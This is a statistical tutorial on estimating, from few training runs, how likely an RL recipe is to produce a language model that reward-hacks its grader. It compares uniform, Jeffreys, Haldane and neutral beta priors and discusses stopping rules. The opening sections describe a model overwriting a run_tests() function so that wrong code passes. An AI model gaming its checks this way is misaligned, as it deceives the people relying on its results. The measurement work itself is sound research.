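# Prior choice and sensitivity in Bayesian estimates of per-run exploit probability

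## Run counts, beta priors and the update rule

When researchers train a language model several times with the same reinforcement learning recipe, some runs may produce a model that cheats its grader while others produce a model that does the task. The per-run exploit probability, p, is the chance that a new run of the recipe produces a model that cheats. Researchers estimate p from k, the number of runs with the exploit, and n, the total number of runs, which is often between three and ten. A Bayesian estimate combines these counts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before anyone looked at the runs. The choice of prior can change the estimate a good deal when there are only five runs, but it would usually matter little with hundreds.

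### Runs, seeds and exploits

In the form of reinforcement learning now common for language models, the model writes several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One such cycle is a step. A run is one complete training under a fixed recipe, often a few hundred steps long. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a recipe as the starting model, the curriculum (which problems the model sees and in what order) and the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

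An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, earned reward for solving programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The environment let the model's code overwrite that function, so the model could submit a wrong solution with a run_tests() that checked nothing and still get the reward for a correct one. The model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before training and about 79% after 200 training steps. Learning an exploit in this way is called reward hacking.

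Runs of one recipe differ in their random choices, which researchers usually vary by changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs differed only in the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the runs. In reinforcement learning, the sampled answers are another source of randomness. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that graphics processors and machine learning software can introduce randomness even with a fixed seed.

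Chance matters a great deal for exploits, because an exploit can spread only after the model happens to produce it and the grader happens to reward it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines exposure as the expected number of rewarded exploit answers per step at the start of training. It is the number of answers per step, times the rate at which the starting model produces the exploit, times the share of exploit answers that the grader accepts.

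The rates below are invented to illustrate how this splits runs. Suppose each step has 256 answers and the grader accepts every instance of the exploit. At a starting rate of 0.09%, the exploit appears in roughly one step out of five, so practically every run will contain it. A run of 200 steps has 51,200 answers. At a starting rate of one in 100,000, there is a 60% chance that none of them contains the exploit, assuming that training on other answers doesn't change the rate. About four runs in ten would then contain it. Each rewarded instance tends to make the next more likely, so an exploit that first appears early in a run has many more steps in which to be amplified than one that first appears at step 190.

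Runs of the same set-up can have different results. One set-up in *Steering RL Training* used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to flag suspected exploits, and left the flagged answers out of the weight updates. One of its three runs still learned the exploit. Large differences between seeds also predate language-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task that differed only in their seeds. Averaging the runs in two groups of five gave significantly different learning curves, although the groups differed only by chance.

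### What p refers to

The per-run exploit probability p is the chance that a new run with a given recipe and length meets a stated criterion for having learned the exploit. A figure for p has no clear meaning without its recipe, length and criterion.

Studies differ a lot in when they count a run as exploiting. Deng and colleagues count a run once at least half of the sampled answers at a step use the exploit. *Steering RL Training* counts a run once exploiting answers outnumber correct ones in a training step. Lyu and colleagues test the model every ten steps on a separate set of problems, and count a run when the exploit's share of answers is at least five percentage points above its starting value at two tests in a row. If the exploit climbed to 10% of answers and stayed there while 30% of answers were correct, only Lyu and colleagues would count the run.

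Studies can also label the same answer differently. Deng and colleagues, who study the same run_tests() loophole, count an answer as an exploit if it includes a rigged test function, even when its code passes the true tests. *Steering RL Training* puts correct answers that define their own test function in a separate class, which made up another 14% of answers after training.

Training length enters because an exploit takes time to spread. If t is the step at which a run first meets the criterion and T is the length of the run, then

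p = P(t ≤ T),

which can only stay level or rise as T grows. In *Steering RL Training* the exploit took over after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. A set of 50-step runs of that recipe would have given k = 0. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of a method against reward hacking in a small simulated world, has a live case of the problem. Its runs with a learned approval signal lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and showed no hacking. Under-training is one possible reason, since "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

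Runs that collapse, so that the model no longer produces usable answers, raise a similar difficulty. Suppose four of ten runs learn the exploit, two collapse and four stay honest. The count is 4 of 10 if collapsed runs are treated as runs without the exploit, and 4 of 8 if the analysis excludes them. Both choices are defensible, but they estimate different probabilities, so a researcher should pick one before seeing the results.

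### Exchangeable runs and shared checkpoints

To estimate p from a count, the analyst has to treat the runs as exchangeable, meaning that any sequence of outcomes is as probable as the same outcomes in another order. In other words, nobody knows anything about run 3 that would set it apart from run 5. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (van Elst, 2018) describes repetitions that are exchangeable and independent, with an unknown but constant probability of success.

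The runs are assumed to be independent given p, so someone who already knew p would learn nothing about the fifth run from the first four. When p is unknown, each run provides evidence about it. The assumption fails if researchers patch the environment after the second run, train the later runs for longer, or drop an odd-looking run without reporting it.

A shared starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) can cause a subtler failure. Nearly all repeated runs begin from one. If the recipe names that checkpoint, this is not a problem, because p then refers to runs from that checkpoint and the runs are exchangeable for that purpose. It becomes a problem when p is meant to describe the whole pipeline, including the earlier training that produced the checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar caveat about its own results, that statistics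 over seeds sharing one initialisation do not measure the variation of the full pipeline.

That variation can be large. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one on the same new task. Accuracy on cases unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. When they fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each with different seeds, the results varied much less for most of the seven. The task was synthetic geometry, with no reinforcement learning or exploits, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect in reward hacking.

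A standard formula shows what is at stake. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same checkpoint, with the checkpoint itself regarded as one draw from all those the pipeline could have produced. The variance of k/n is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent runs, so n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, five runs would be worth 1.7, and no number of runs from a single checkpoint would ever be worth more than two. One remedy is to count by checkpoint as well as by run. Lyu and colleagues do this: 33 of their main runs come from only three starting policies, and they repeat their central comparison with each checkpoint counted once.

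### Why there are so few runs

Runs take too much compute to repeat freely. Each run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 processors, and the project made three runs of each set-up. Deng and colleagues report that one run with a small, 4-billion-parameter model took an average of about 49 processor-hours on older A100s, so their ten runs per recipe took nearly 500 processor-hours. Lyu and colleagues used three seeds per condition. The same limit applies beyond language models. Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs was the prevailing practice in 2021, when five runs on each of some fifty Atari games already took more than 1,000 processor-days.

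These numbers are low even for measuring an average score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that thirty can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. With a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.05 in the score, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 runs per arm and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

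A yes-or-no outcome is noisy. If p is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single run's outcome, 0.22 for k/n with five runs, and 0.05 for k/n with a hundred runs.

The usual textbook error bar also fails here. For 1 of 5, the normal approximation gives 0.2 ± 0.35, which runs from −0.15 to 0.55 and so includes impossible negative probabilities. This approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against it when data are scarce and recommends Bayesian intervals, or better-suited methods from classical statistics, as much more reliable.

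### From prior to posterior

D'Agostini, in *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, distinguishes a direct problem from an inverse one. The direct problem is to find the probability of a count for a given p, and the binomial distribution solves it:

P(k | p) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs have the exploit. The inverse problem is the one researchers face: they have k and want p.

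The link between the two is the likelihood, which is the same formula read as a function of p with k held at its observed value. For 1 of 5 the likelihood is 5p(1 − p)^4. It equals 0.41 at p = 0.2, 0.16 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.8. The result thus favours 0.2 over 0.5 by a factor of 2.6, and over 0.8 by a factor of 64. (The formula assumes correct labels. D'Agostini goes on to counts in which some of the successes are spurious, and a monitor that sometimes mistakes honest runs for hacked ones would also need an extra term.)

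Calculating probabilities for p requires a prior as well as the likelihood. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density, which describes the uncertainty about p after the runs, is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood.

A convenient family of priors for a probability is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b), with a and b both positive, has the density

f(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), for p between 0 and 1.

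The constant B(a, b), called the beta function, makes the total area equal to one. When a and b are whole numbers, it equals (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!, and the gamma function extends it to fractions. The mean is a/(a + b) and the variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), so for a fixed mean, a larger a + b makes the distribution narrower.

The convenience lies in the multiplication. The prior contributes p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) and the likelihood contributes p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Adding the exponents gives

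p^(a+k−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1),

and this is again the shape of a beta distribution. All the constants that do not involve p disappear when the analyst rescales the area to one. The update rule is therefore

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Each run with the exploit adds 1 to a, and each run without it adds 1 to b. The posterior doesn't depend on the order of the runs, or on whether a and b are updated after each run or once at the end.

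Because the update rule adds one to a or b for each new run, a Beta(a, b) prior acts like having already seen a runs with the exploit and b runs without it. The sum a + b is the prior sample size (van Elst calls it the prior effective sample size). Neither a nor b has to be a whole number, so a prior can count as half a run of each kind.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is flat, but it affects the posterior mean as much as two extra runs would, one with an exploit and one without. For the mean, a beta prior counts as a + b runs. The uniform prior doesn't move the posterior's peak, which stays at k/n because the exponents in the prior density, a − 1 and b − 1, are both zero.

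The posterior mean makes the pull of the prior explicit. It is (a + k)/(a + b + n), which rearranges to

posterior mean = w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w) × k/n, with w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

So the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share, with weight w on the prior mean. Suppose that 3 of 5 runs exploit, and take two priors with the same mean of 0.2, Beta(1, 4) and Beta(10, 40). Beta(1, 4) counts for five runs, so it has weight 0.5 and gives a posterior mean of 0.40. Beta(10, 40) counts for fifty runs, so it has weight 0.91 and gives 0.24. Stating only a prior's mean therefore omits how many runs it counts for, which determines how far the data can move the estimate.

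Researchers often summarise the posterior distribution by a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated posterior probability. The central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side, so given the prior and the runs, there is a 95% probability that p lies inside it. A classical 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

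### Predicting further runs

Often the practical question concerns the next run, or the next few, more than p itself. For a single further run the answer is simple. If p were known, the chance of an exploit would be p. With p uncertain, the predictive probability is the average of p over the posterior, which is just the posterior mean:

P(next run exploits) = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

With the uniform prior this becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession.

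For j exploits in m further runs, the analyst averages the binomial formula over the posterior in the same way. Write A = a + k and B′ = b + n − k for the updated parameters. The integrand is

C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m−j) × p^(A−1) (1 − p)^(B′−1) / B(A, B′).

The powers of p and 1 − p combine into the shape of Beta(A + j, B′ + m − j), whose area is B(A + j, B′ + m − j). Hence

P(j of m) = C(m, j) × B(A + j, B′ + m − j) / B(A, B′).

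The number of further runs that contain an exploit follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is wider than a binomial with p set to the posterior mean, because the runs all share the same unknown p. If p is high, an exploit is more likely in every one of them.

### A worked case: one exploit in five runs

Suppose the exploit appears in one of five runs of a recipe. The two most common default priors, which are set by general rules without knowledge of the case, are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5).

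After one exploit in five runs, the uniform prior updates to Beta(1 + 1, 1 + 4) = Beta(2, 5). Its mean is 2/7, or 0.29, which is the average of the prior mean of 0.5 and the observed rate of 0.2, with weights 2/7 and 5/7. The central 95% credible interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The Jeffreys prior has the weight of one run, compared with two for the uniform prior, and updates to Beta(1.5, 4.5), with mean 0.25 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.63. Both posterior means are above the observed rate because both priors have a mean of 0.5. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25 is small relative to the width of the intervals.

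Under the uniform prior, runs are exchangeable, so the probability of a sequence depends on how many exploits it contains and not on their order. Suppose the only exploit in five runs appeared in the third. The predicted chance of an exploit starts at 1/2, falls to 1/3 and then 1/4 after two clean runs, rises to 2/5 after the exploit, and falls to 1/3 and then 2/7 after the last two clean runs. The probability of this exact sequence is the product of the predicted probabilities of each outcome, 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 × 2/3 = 1/30. If the exploit had come first or last, the factors would be different but the product would still be 1/30. The exploit has five possible positions, so the probability of exactly one exploit in five runs is 5/30, or 1/6. The uniform prior assigns the same 1/6 to each of the six possible counts from zero to five. Van Elst derives the general result that, for n runs,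 every count from 0 to n has prior probability 1/(n + 1).

Suppose the researchers plan five more runs. The beta-binomial formula gives the probabilities below. The last column comes from an ordinary binomial with p fixed at 2/7, which ignores the uncertainty about p.

| Exploits in five further runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | p fixed at 2/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 34% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 37% |
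| 2 | 23% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Fixing p understates the probability of both very low and very high exploit counts in a second batch. The probability of no exploits is about one in five with p fixed, more than one in four under the uniform prior and one in three under the Jeffreys prior. The probability of four or more is 2.6% with p fixed and 6.7% under the uniform prior. A second batch with no exploits would therefore be unsurprising after 1 of 5, and poor evidence that anything about the recipe had changed.

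## Uniform, Jeffreys and other default priors

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have the form Beta(a, a), which treats runs with the exploit and clean runs alike. The uniform prior sets a to 1 and the Jeffreys prior sets it to 1/2. For one exploit in five runs, they gave posterior means of 0.29 and 0.25, respectively. Two less common defaults, Haldane's prior and the neutral prior, set a to 0 and 1/3, respectively. Each of the four priors rests on a different idea of what it means to know nothing about p. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) finds no universal consensus on which to use.

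### The uniform prior and the rule of succession

According to *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016), Thomas Bayes was the first to use a uniform prior for the parameter of a binomial distribution. His essay on the problem was published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace later justified such choices by the principle of insufficient reason, which gives each of m possibilities probability 1/m if nothing favours any one of them. Dividing the range of p into ten equal slices and giving each a probability of 1/10, then repeating this with ever thinner slices, leads to the flat density of Beta(1, 1).

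Bayes also argued that someone who knows nothing about an event has no grounds for expecting it to happen one number of times rather than another in n trials. The uniform prior makes all n + 1 counts equally probable, as its 1/6 for each count in five runs illustrated, and it is the only prior that does so for every n. If the counts are equally probable, the probability that an exploit occurs in all n runs is 1/(n + 1). That probability is also the prior mean of pⁿ, so equal probabilities for every n fix the means of p, p², p³ and so on, and only one distribution between 0 and 1 has those means. The condition must hold for every n because, for a single run, any prior with a mean of 0.5, including the Jeffreys prior, makes the two counts equally probable.

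The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule of succession gives sensible forecasts for the next run, but it makes a long clean series improbable even after several clean runs. Before any runs, the chance that all N runs in a series will be clean is 1/(N + 1), and the chance that the first n will be clean is 1/(n + 1). After n clean runs, the chance that the whole series will be clean is therefore (n + 1)/(N + 1). With five clean runs and N = 100, that is only 6%. It approaches zero as N grows, because a continuous prior gives no probability to p = 0 exactly. Under such a prior, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) puts it, "even perfect evidence cannot justify a universal law".

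Researchers may well want to give p = 0 some prior probability, for instance because the grader may not have the flaw at all. Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* (1939) shaped the modern theory of default priors, proposed setting aside part of the prior probability for p = 0 and p = 1. With a quarter at each extreme, the probability of p = 0 after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 0.75 after five. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020), which gives the formula, calls this approach ingenious but ad hoc. A mix of clean runs and exploits rules out both extremes, so the extra weight then has no effect.

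### Flat on which scale?

The main objection to the uniform prior is that a prior that is flat for p is not flat for other ways of expressing the same quantity. Many statistical models use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) points out that a uniform prior on p becomes a bell-shaped logistic density on this scale. A small step in the log-odds corresponds to a step p(1 − p) times as large in p, so the density of the log-odds is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. Log-odds between −1 and 1 (p from 0.27 to 0.73) get a probability of 0.46, but the equally wide range from −4 to −2 (p from 0.02 to 0.12) gets only 0.10. Someone who knows nothing about p presumably knows nothing about its log-odds either, and could just as well have started with a flat prior on the log-odds.

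The problem can arise without logarithms. Suppose one team estimates p, the probability that a single run exploits. Another trains models in batches of three and estimates q = 1 − (1 − p)³, the probability that a batch contains at least one exploit. To express ignorance, each team puts a uniform prior on the quantity it estimates. The uniform prior on q is equivalent to a Beta(1, 3) prior on p, with density 3(1 − p)². If both teams see the same five runs with one exploit, the posterior mean for p is 0.29 for the first team and 0.22 for the second.

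Bayes's argument assigns equal probabilities to the possible counts of runs with the exploit. These counts are the same whether researchers think in terms of p, its log-odds or q, so the argument leads to the same prior each time. But equal probabilities for the counts are a substantive expectation. They imply, for example, that five runs will all turn out the same way with probability one third. A researcher who thinks that most recipes lead to the exploit either nearly always or hardly ever would expect agreement more often than that.

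### Deriving the Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, describe how he began with distances between probability distributions. Two values of p are far apart in this sense if they lead to clearly different distributions of results, whatever scale a researcher uses. For neighbouring values, the distance depends on the Fisher information, which measures how well data can distinguish a value from those close to it.

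For a single run, let x be 1 if the run exploits and 0 if it is clean. The logarithm of the likelihood is

x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is x/p − (1 − x)/(1 − p). The slope therefore equals 1/p with probability p, and −1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

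The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. A set of n runs carries n times the information of one run, but normalizing the prior removes this constant factor, so the prior is the same for any number of runs fixed in advance.

The Fisher information from one run is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. Results vary less when p is close to 0 or 1, so a given difference in p is easier to detect there. For example, telling 0.01 from 0.06 takes far fewer runs than telling 0.48 from 0.53. The Jeffreys prior gives equal probability to intervals of p whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart, so it puts more probability near 0 and 1.

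Invariance under reparameterisation follows from the chain rule. On another scale φ, the slope of the log-likelihood is dp/dφ times as large, so

√I(φ) = √I(p) × |dp/dφ|.

Any probability density changes by this same factor when it is converted from p to φ. A researcher can therefore apply Jeffreys's rule to p and convert the result to φ, or apply the rule to φ directly, and get the same distribution. For the log-odds, dp/dφ is p(1 − p), and both routes give a density proportional to √(p(1 − p)). With this rule, the two teams in the earlier example would both get a posterior mean of 0.25 for p. The density is not flat on every scale. Brümmer (2011), in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, identifies arcsin(2p − 1) as the scale on which it is flat.

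Another argument for the Jeffreys prior is coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (Lewis, 2013) reviews results showing that, with one unknown parameter, one-sided credible intervals from the Jeffreys prior approach their stated coverage faster than those from any other prior as the data grow. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that this result must be applied carefully to discrete data such as counts. Five runs can produce only six different counts, so a large-sample theorem gives little assurance about coverage in that case.

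Beta(1/2, 1/2) is U-shaped. It gives a probability of 41% that p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. The effect is already visible in the prior probabilities for three runs:

| Exploits in three runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5/16 |

Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability of no exploits in three runs is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, where each factor is the predicted chance that a run is clean given that all earlier runs were. The probability that the three runs agree, meaning that all of them or none of them contain an exploit, is 5/8 under the Jeffreys prior and 1/2 under the uniform prior. The derivation uses no information about reward hacking, so it gives a researcher no reason to believe that runs agree this often.

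Jeffreys was only loosely committed to the prior now named after him. Robert and colleagues quote a passage where he introduces it and adds that "we may as well use the uniform distribution", although he later called both the uniform and the Haldane priors rather unsatisfactory. He also thought that an ordinary change of prior was "comparable with the effect of one extra observation". Moving from the Jeffreys to the uniform prior fits that description, since it raises the prior sample size from one run to two.

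### Haldane's prior and the neutral prior

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed Beta(0, 0) in 1932. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is equivalent to a flat prior on the log-odds of p. It is attractive because it adds no runs to the observed data. The posterior mean is therefore exactly k/n, or 0.2 for one exploit in five runs.

The area under this density is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled to one, and statisticians call such a prior improper. Bayes' theorem can still produce a proper posterior from it if the data include at least one exploit and one clean run. For example, one exploit in five runs gives Beta(1, 4). Five clean runs would give Beta(0, 5), which still has infinite area near p = 0, so there is no posterior distribution. If all five runs exploit, the area is infinite near p = 1, and again there is no posterior distribution.

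Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers removes the infinity but creates a very informative prior. In *Approximation of improper priors*, Bioche and Druilhet (2016) prove that when a sequence of proper priors approaches an improper one, the probability inside any fixed closed range that excludes the ends shrinks to zero. Beta(0.01, 0.01) has more than 95% of its probability below p = 0.01 or above p = 0.99. With this prior, the estimated chance of an exploit in the next run would be about 1% after a single clean run.

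Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), aims to put the posterior median at the observed rate, so that p is as likely to be above k/n as below it. The median of Beta(a, b) is approximately

(a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3).

With a Beta(c, c) prior and k exploits in n runs, the posterior median is about (k + c − 1/3)/(n + 2c − 2/3), which reduces to k/n under the neutral prior, where c is 1/3. After one exploit in five runs, the probability that p exceeds 0.2 is 0.66 under the uniform prior, 0.55 under the Jeffreys prior, 0.41 under Haldane's and just over 0.50 under the neutral prior.

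More runs do not necessarily balance the posterior around the observed rate k/n. For one event in 40 observations, Kerman reports posterior probabilities that p exceeds 1/40 of 0.73 under the uniform prior, 0.57 under Jeffreys, 0.37 under Haldane and 0.51 under the neutral prior. The imbalance matters when a decision depends on whether p probably exceeds some threshold, as in the early drug trials that motivated the work. These probabilities are the same on every scale, since p exceeds k/n exactly when its log-odds exceed those of k/n, so the neutral prior stays balanced.

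It is less clear why a posterior should have its median at the observed rate. A researcher may have good reason to think that one exploit in five runs was lucky or unlucky. The property also fails when k is 0 or n, because the observed rate is then at the end of p's range and the posterior cannot have probability on both sides of it. The neutral prior is also more U-shaped than the Jeffreys prior. It gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 exploits in three runs probabilities of 7/20, 3/20, 3/20 and 7/20. Kerman accepts that "noninformative" is only a conventional label for these priors, and that choosing one always means choosing how much information to add.

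### When the Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule

The derivation of Beta(1/2, 1/2) assumed that researchers fix the number of runs in advance. If compute is scarce, they may instead train new runs only until one exploits. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (Sun and Berger, 2008) shows that when the number of runs N is random, the Fisher information in the whole experiment is E(N) × I(p), where E(N) is the expected number of runs for a given p. The Jeffreys prior therefore gains a factor of √E(N).

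Waiting for the first exploit takes 1/p runs on average, so the prior becomes proportional to

√(1/p) × 1/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/(p√(1 − p)).

The Jeffreys prior for a plan that stops at the first exploit is formally Beta(0, 1/2). It favours small values of p more strongly than Beta(1/2, 1/2) does because the plan collects more data when p is small. The plan takes two runs on average if p is 0.5 and a hundred if p is 0.01, so the experiment as a whole discriminates better among small values.

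If the first exploit comes on run five, the likelihood is p(1 − p)⁴ and the posterior is Beta(1, 4.5), with a mean of 0.18 and a central 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.56. With five runs fixed in advance, one exploit gave a mean of 0.25 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.63, even though the runs and their seeds could be identical in both cases.

Real plans usually cap the number of runs. If the researchers stop at the first exploit or after five runs, whichever comes first, the expected number of runs is E(N) = (1 − (1 − p)⁵)/p. An exploit on the fifth run then gives a posterior mean of 0.23 under the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior gives 0.29 under all three plans.

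The open-ended plan's prior is improper, and the posterior remains improper until an exploit appears, so a researcher who checks the results after four clean runs has no posterior distribution.

The Jeffreys prior also makes it awkward to combine experiments with different stopping rules. Suppose one laboratory plans exactly five runs and another stops at its first exploit. Updating the first laboratory's Jeffreys prior on both sets of runs gives a different posterior from updating the second's. Lewis proposes adding the Fisher information from the two experiments and deriving one prior from the sum. For n fixed runs and a second experiment that stops after r exploits, that prior is proportional to √(r + np)/(p√(1 − p)). The order of the experiments then no longer matters, but each new experiment with a different plan changes the prior for all the earlier data.

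### The dispute over the likelihood principle

The likelihood principle holds that two results should lead to the same conclusions about p if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. If the number of runs is fixed at five, the likelihood for one exploit is 5p(1 − p)⁴. If runs continue until the first exploit and it occurs on run five, the likelihood is p(1 − p)⁴. The factor of 5 does not depend on p, so the principle requires the same inference from both results.

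Classical tests violate the principle directly. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) illustrates this with 3 successes in 12 trials, and the exploit example works the same way. A test of whether p is at least 0.5 uses the probability of getting a result this low or lower if p were exactly 0.5. If researchers fix the number of runs at five, this is the probability of at most one exploit, 6/32, or 0.19. If they run until the first exploit, it is the probability that the first four runs are clean, 1/16, or 0.06.

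It is widely agreed that a Jeffreys prior chosen to suit the stopping rule also violates the likelihood principle. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) and Peña and Berger's *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) both list such priors among the violations. The violation comes from letting the sampling plan determine the prior, not from the updating step. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) show in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* that two results with proportional likelihoods always lead to the same posterior from the same prior, because the constant cancels. Whether it is a mistake to let the plan determine the prior remains an open question.

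If a prior describes beliefs about p, it should not depend on the stopping rule. A plan to stop at the first exploit does not change the recipe or the grader, so it should not change anyone's opinion of p. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) remarks that, for Bayesians with proper priors, a form of the likelihood principle follows from the rule of conditional probability. The statistician Seymour Geisser rejected the Jeffreys prior because it depends on the stopping rule, and recommended the uniform prior instead.

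The stopping rule is irrelevant only if the decision to stop carries no information about p beyond the results already in the analysis. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes stopping rules that do carry such information. If a team stops its runs because an engineer has read the grader's code and found the flaw, the decision to stop is evidence about p, and an analysis of the counts alone would omit it.

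The opposing view is that a default prior is a tool for getting good performance from a particular experiment. Lewis reports that George Box and George Tiao found different Jeffreys priors for the two plans and concluded that the inferences should differ too. Lewis then tested this by simulation, with true chances between 0.01 and 0.11 and plans based on 40 trials or two events. Posterior probabilities matched the long-run frequencies much better when the prior suited the plan, and Lewis counts this as evidence against the likelihood principle. A supporter of the principle can reject this evidence, because coverage is an average over results that did not occur, which the principle makes irrelevant once the actual result is known.

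de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, take a similar view of what default priors are. Since such priors are at least as much tools as beliefs, they argue, each should come with a precise statement of which inferences it can support. By that standard, a report that uses the Jeffreys prior should state the stopping rule.

Birnbaum's 1962 theorem, which derives the likelihood principle from two milder principles, was meant to settle the matter for all statisticians, including those who use no priors. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to do exactly five runs (heads) or to continue until the first exploit (tails). The conditionality principle is that the plan not chosen is irrelevant once the coin has landed. The sufficiency principle is that two results of the same experiment should lead to the same inference if a summary that keeps all the information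 about p has the same value for both. Within the coin-toss experiment, "heads, then one exploit in five runs" and "tails, then a first exploit on run five" meet that condition. By conditionality, each should lead to the same inference as the corresponding result from an experiment without a coin, so those two results must also lead to the same inference as each other.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects to the chaining step in the proof. The two principles justify each link in the chain, but Evans argues that accepting every link does not require treating the results at the two ends as equivalent. One example compares a single planned run that succeeds with a series planned to stop at the first success, which comes on the first run. Both have likelihood p, yet neither principle connects them directly. Peña and Berger reply that if each result leads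 to one definite inference, equal inferences at every link imply equal inferences at the two ends.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota have since proved a version of the theorem for finite experiments and finitely many parameter values, and checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In their setting, any procedure that satisfies conditionality for all experiments also satisfies the likelihood principle. Whether conditionality should require inferences to be strictly equal remains open. Many frequentists would say it should not, because they regard the probabilities of other possible results as part of the evidence.

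A researcher can keep the prior from depending on the stopping rule by always using Beta(1/2, 1/2). If only the last of five runs produces an exploit, the posterior mean is then 0.25 under every stopping rule, consistent with the likelihood principle. But Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior when runs continue until the first exploit, so the coverage argument for Beta(1/2, 1/2) does not apply in that case.

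## How much the prior matters when some runs exploit and others do not

When some runs exploit and others do not, choosing between the uniform and Jeffreys priors makes little difference to the estimated mean, although statisticians have argued over the two for decades. After one exploit in five runs, the posterior mean is 0.29 under the uniform prior and 0.25 under the Jeffreys prior, and no other mixed result puts them further apart. Decisions about which runs to count, or what qualifies as an exploit, often move the estimate more. An informative prior that carries as much weight as twenty runs can move it more than all of these choices combined.

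### The gap between the two means

After k exploits in n runs, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior. The difference is

[(k + 1)(n + 1) − (k + 1/2)(n + 2)] / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The first product expands to kn + k + n + 1 and the second to kn + 2k + n/2 + 1. Most terms cancel, which leaves

uniform mean − Jeffreys mean = (n/2 − k) / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

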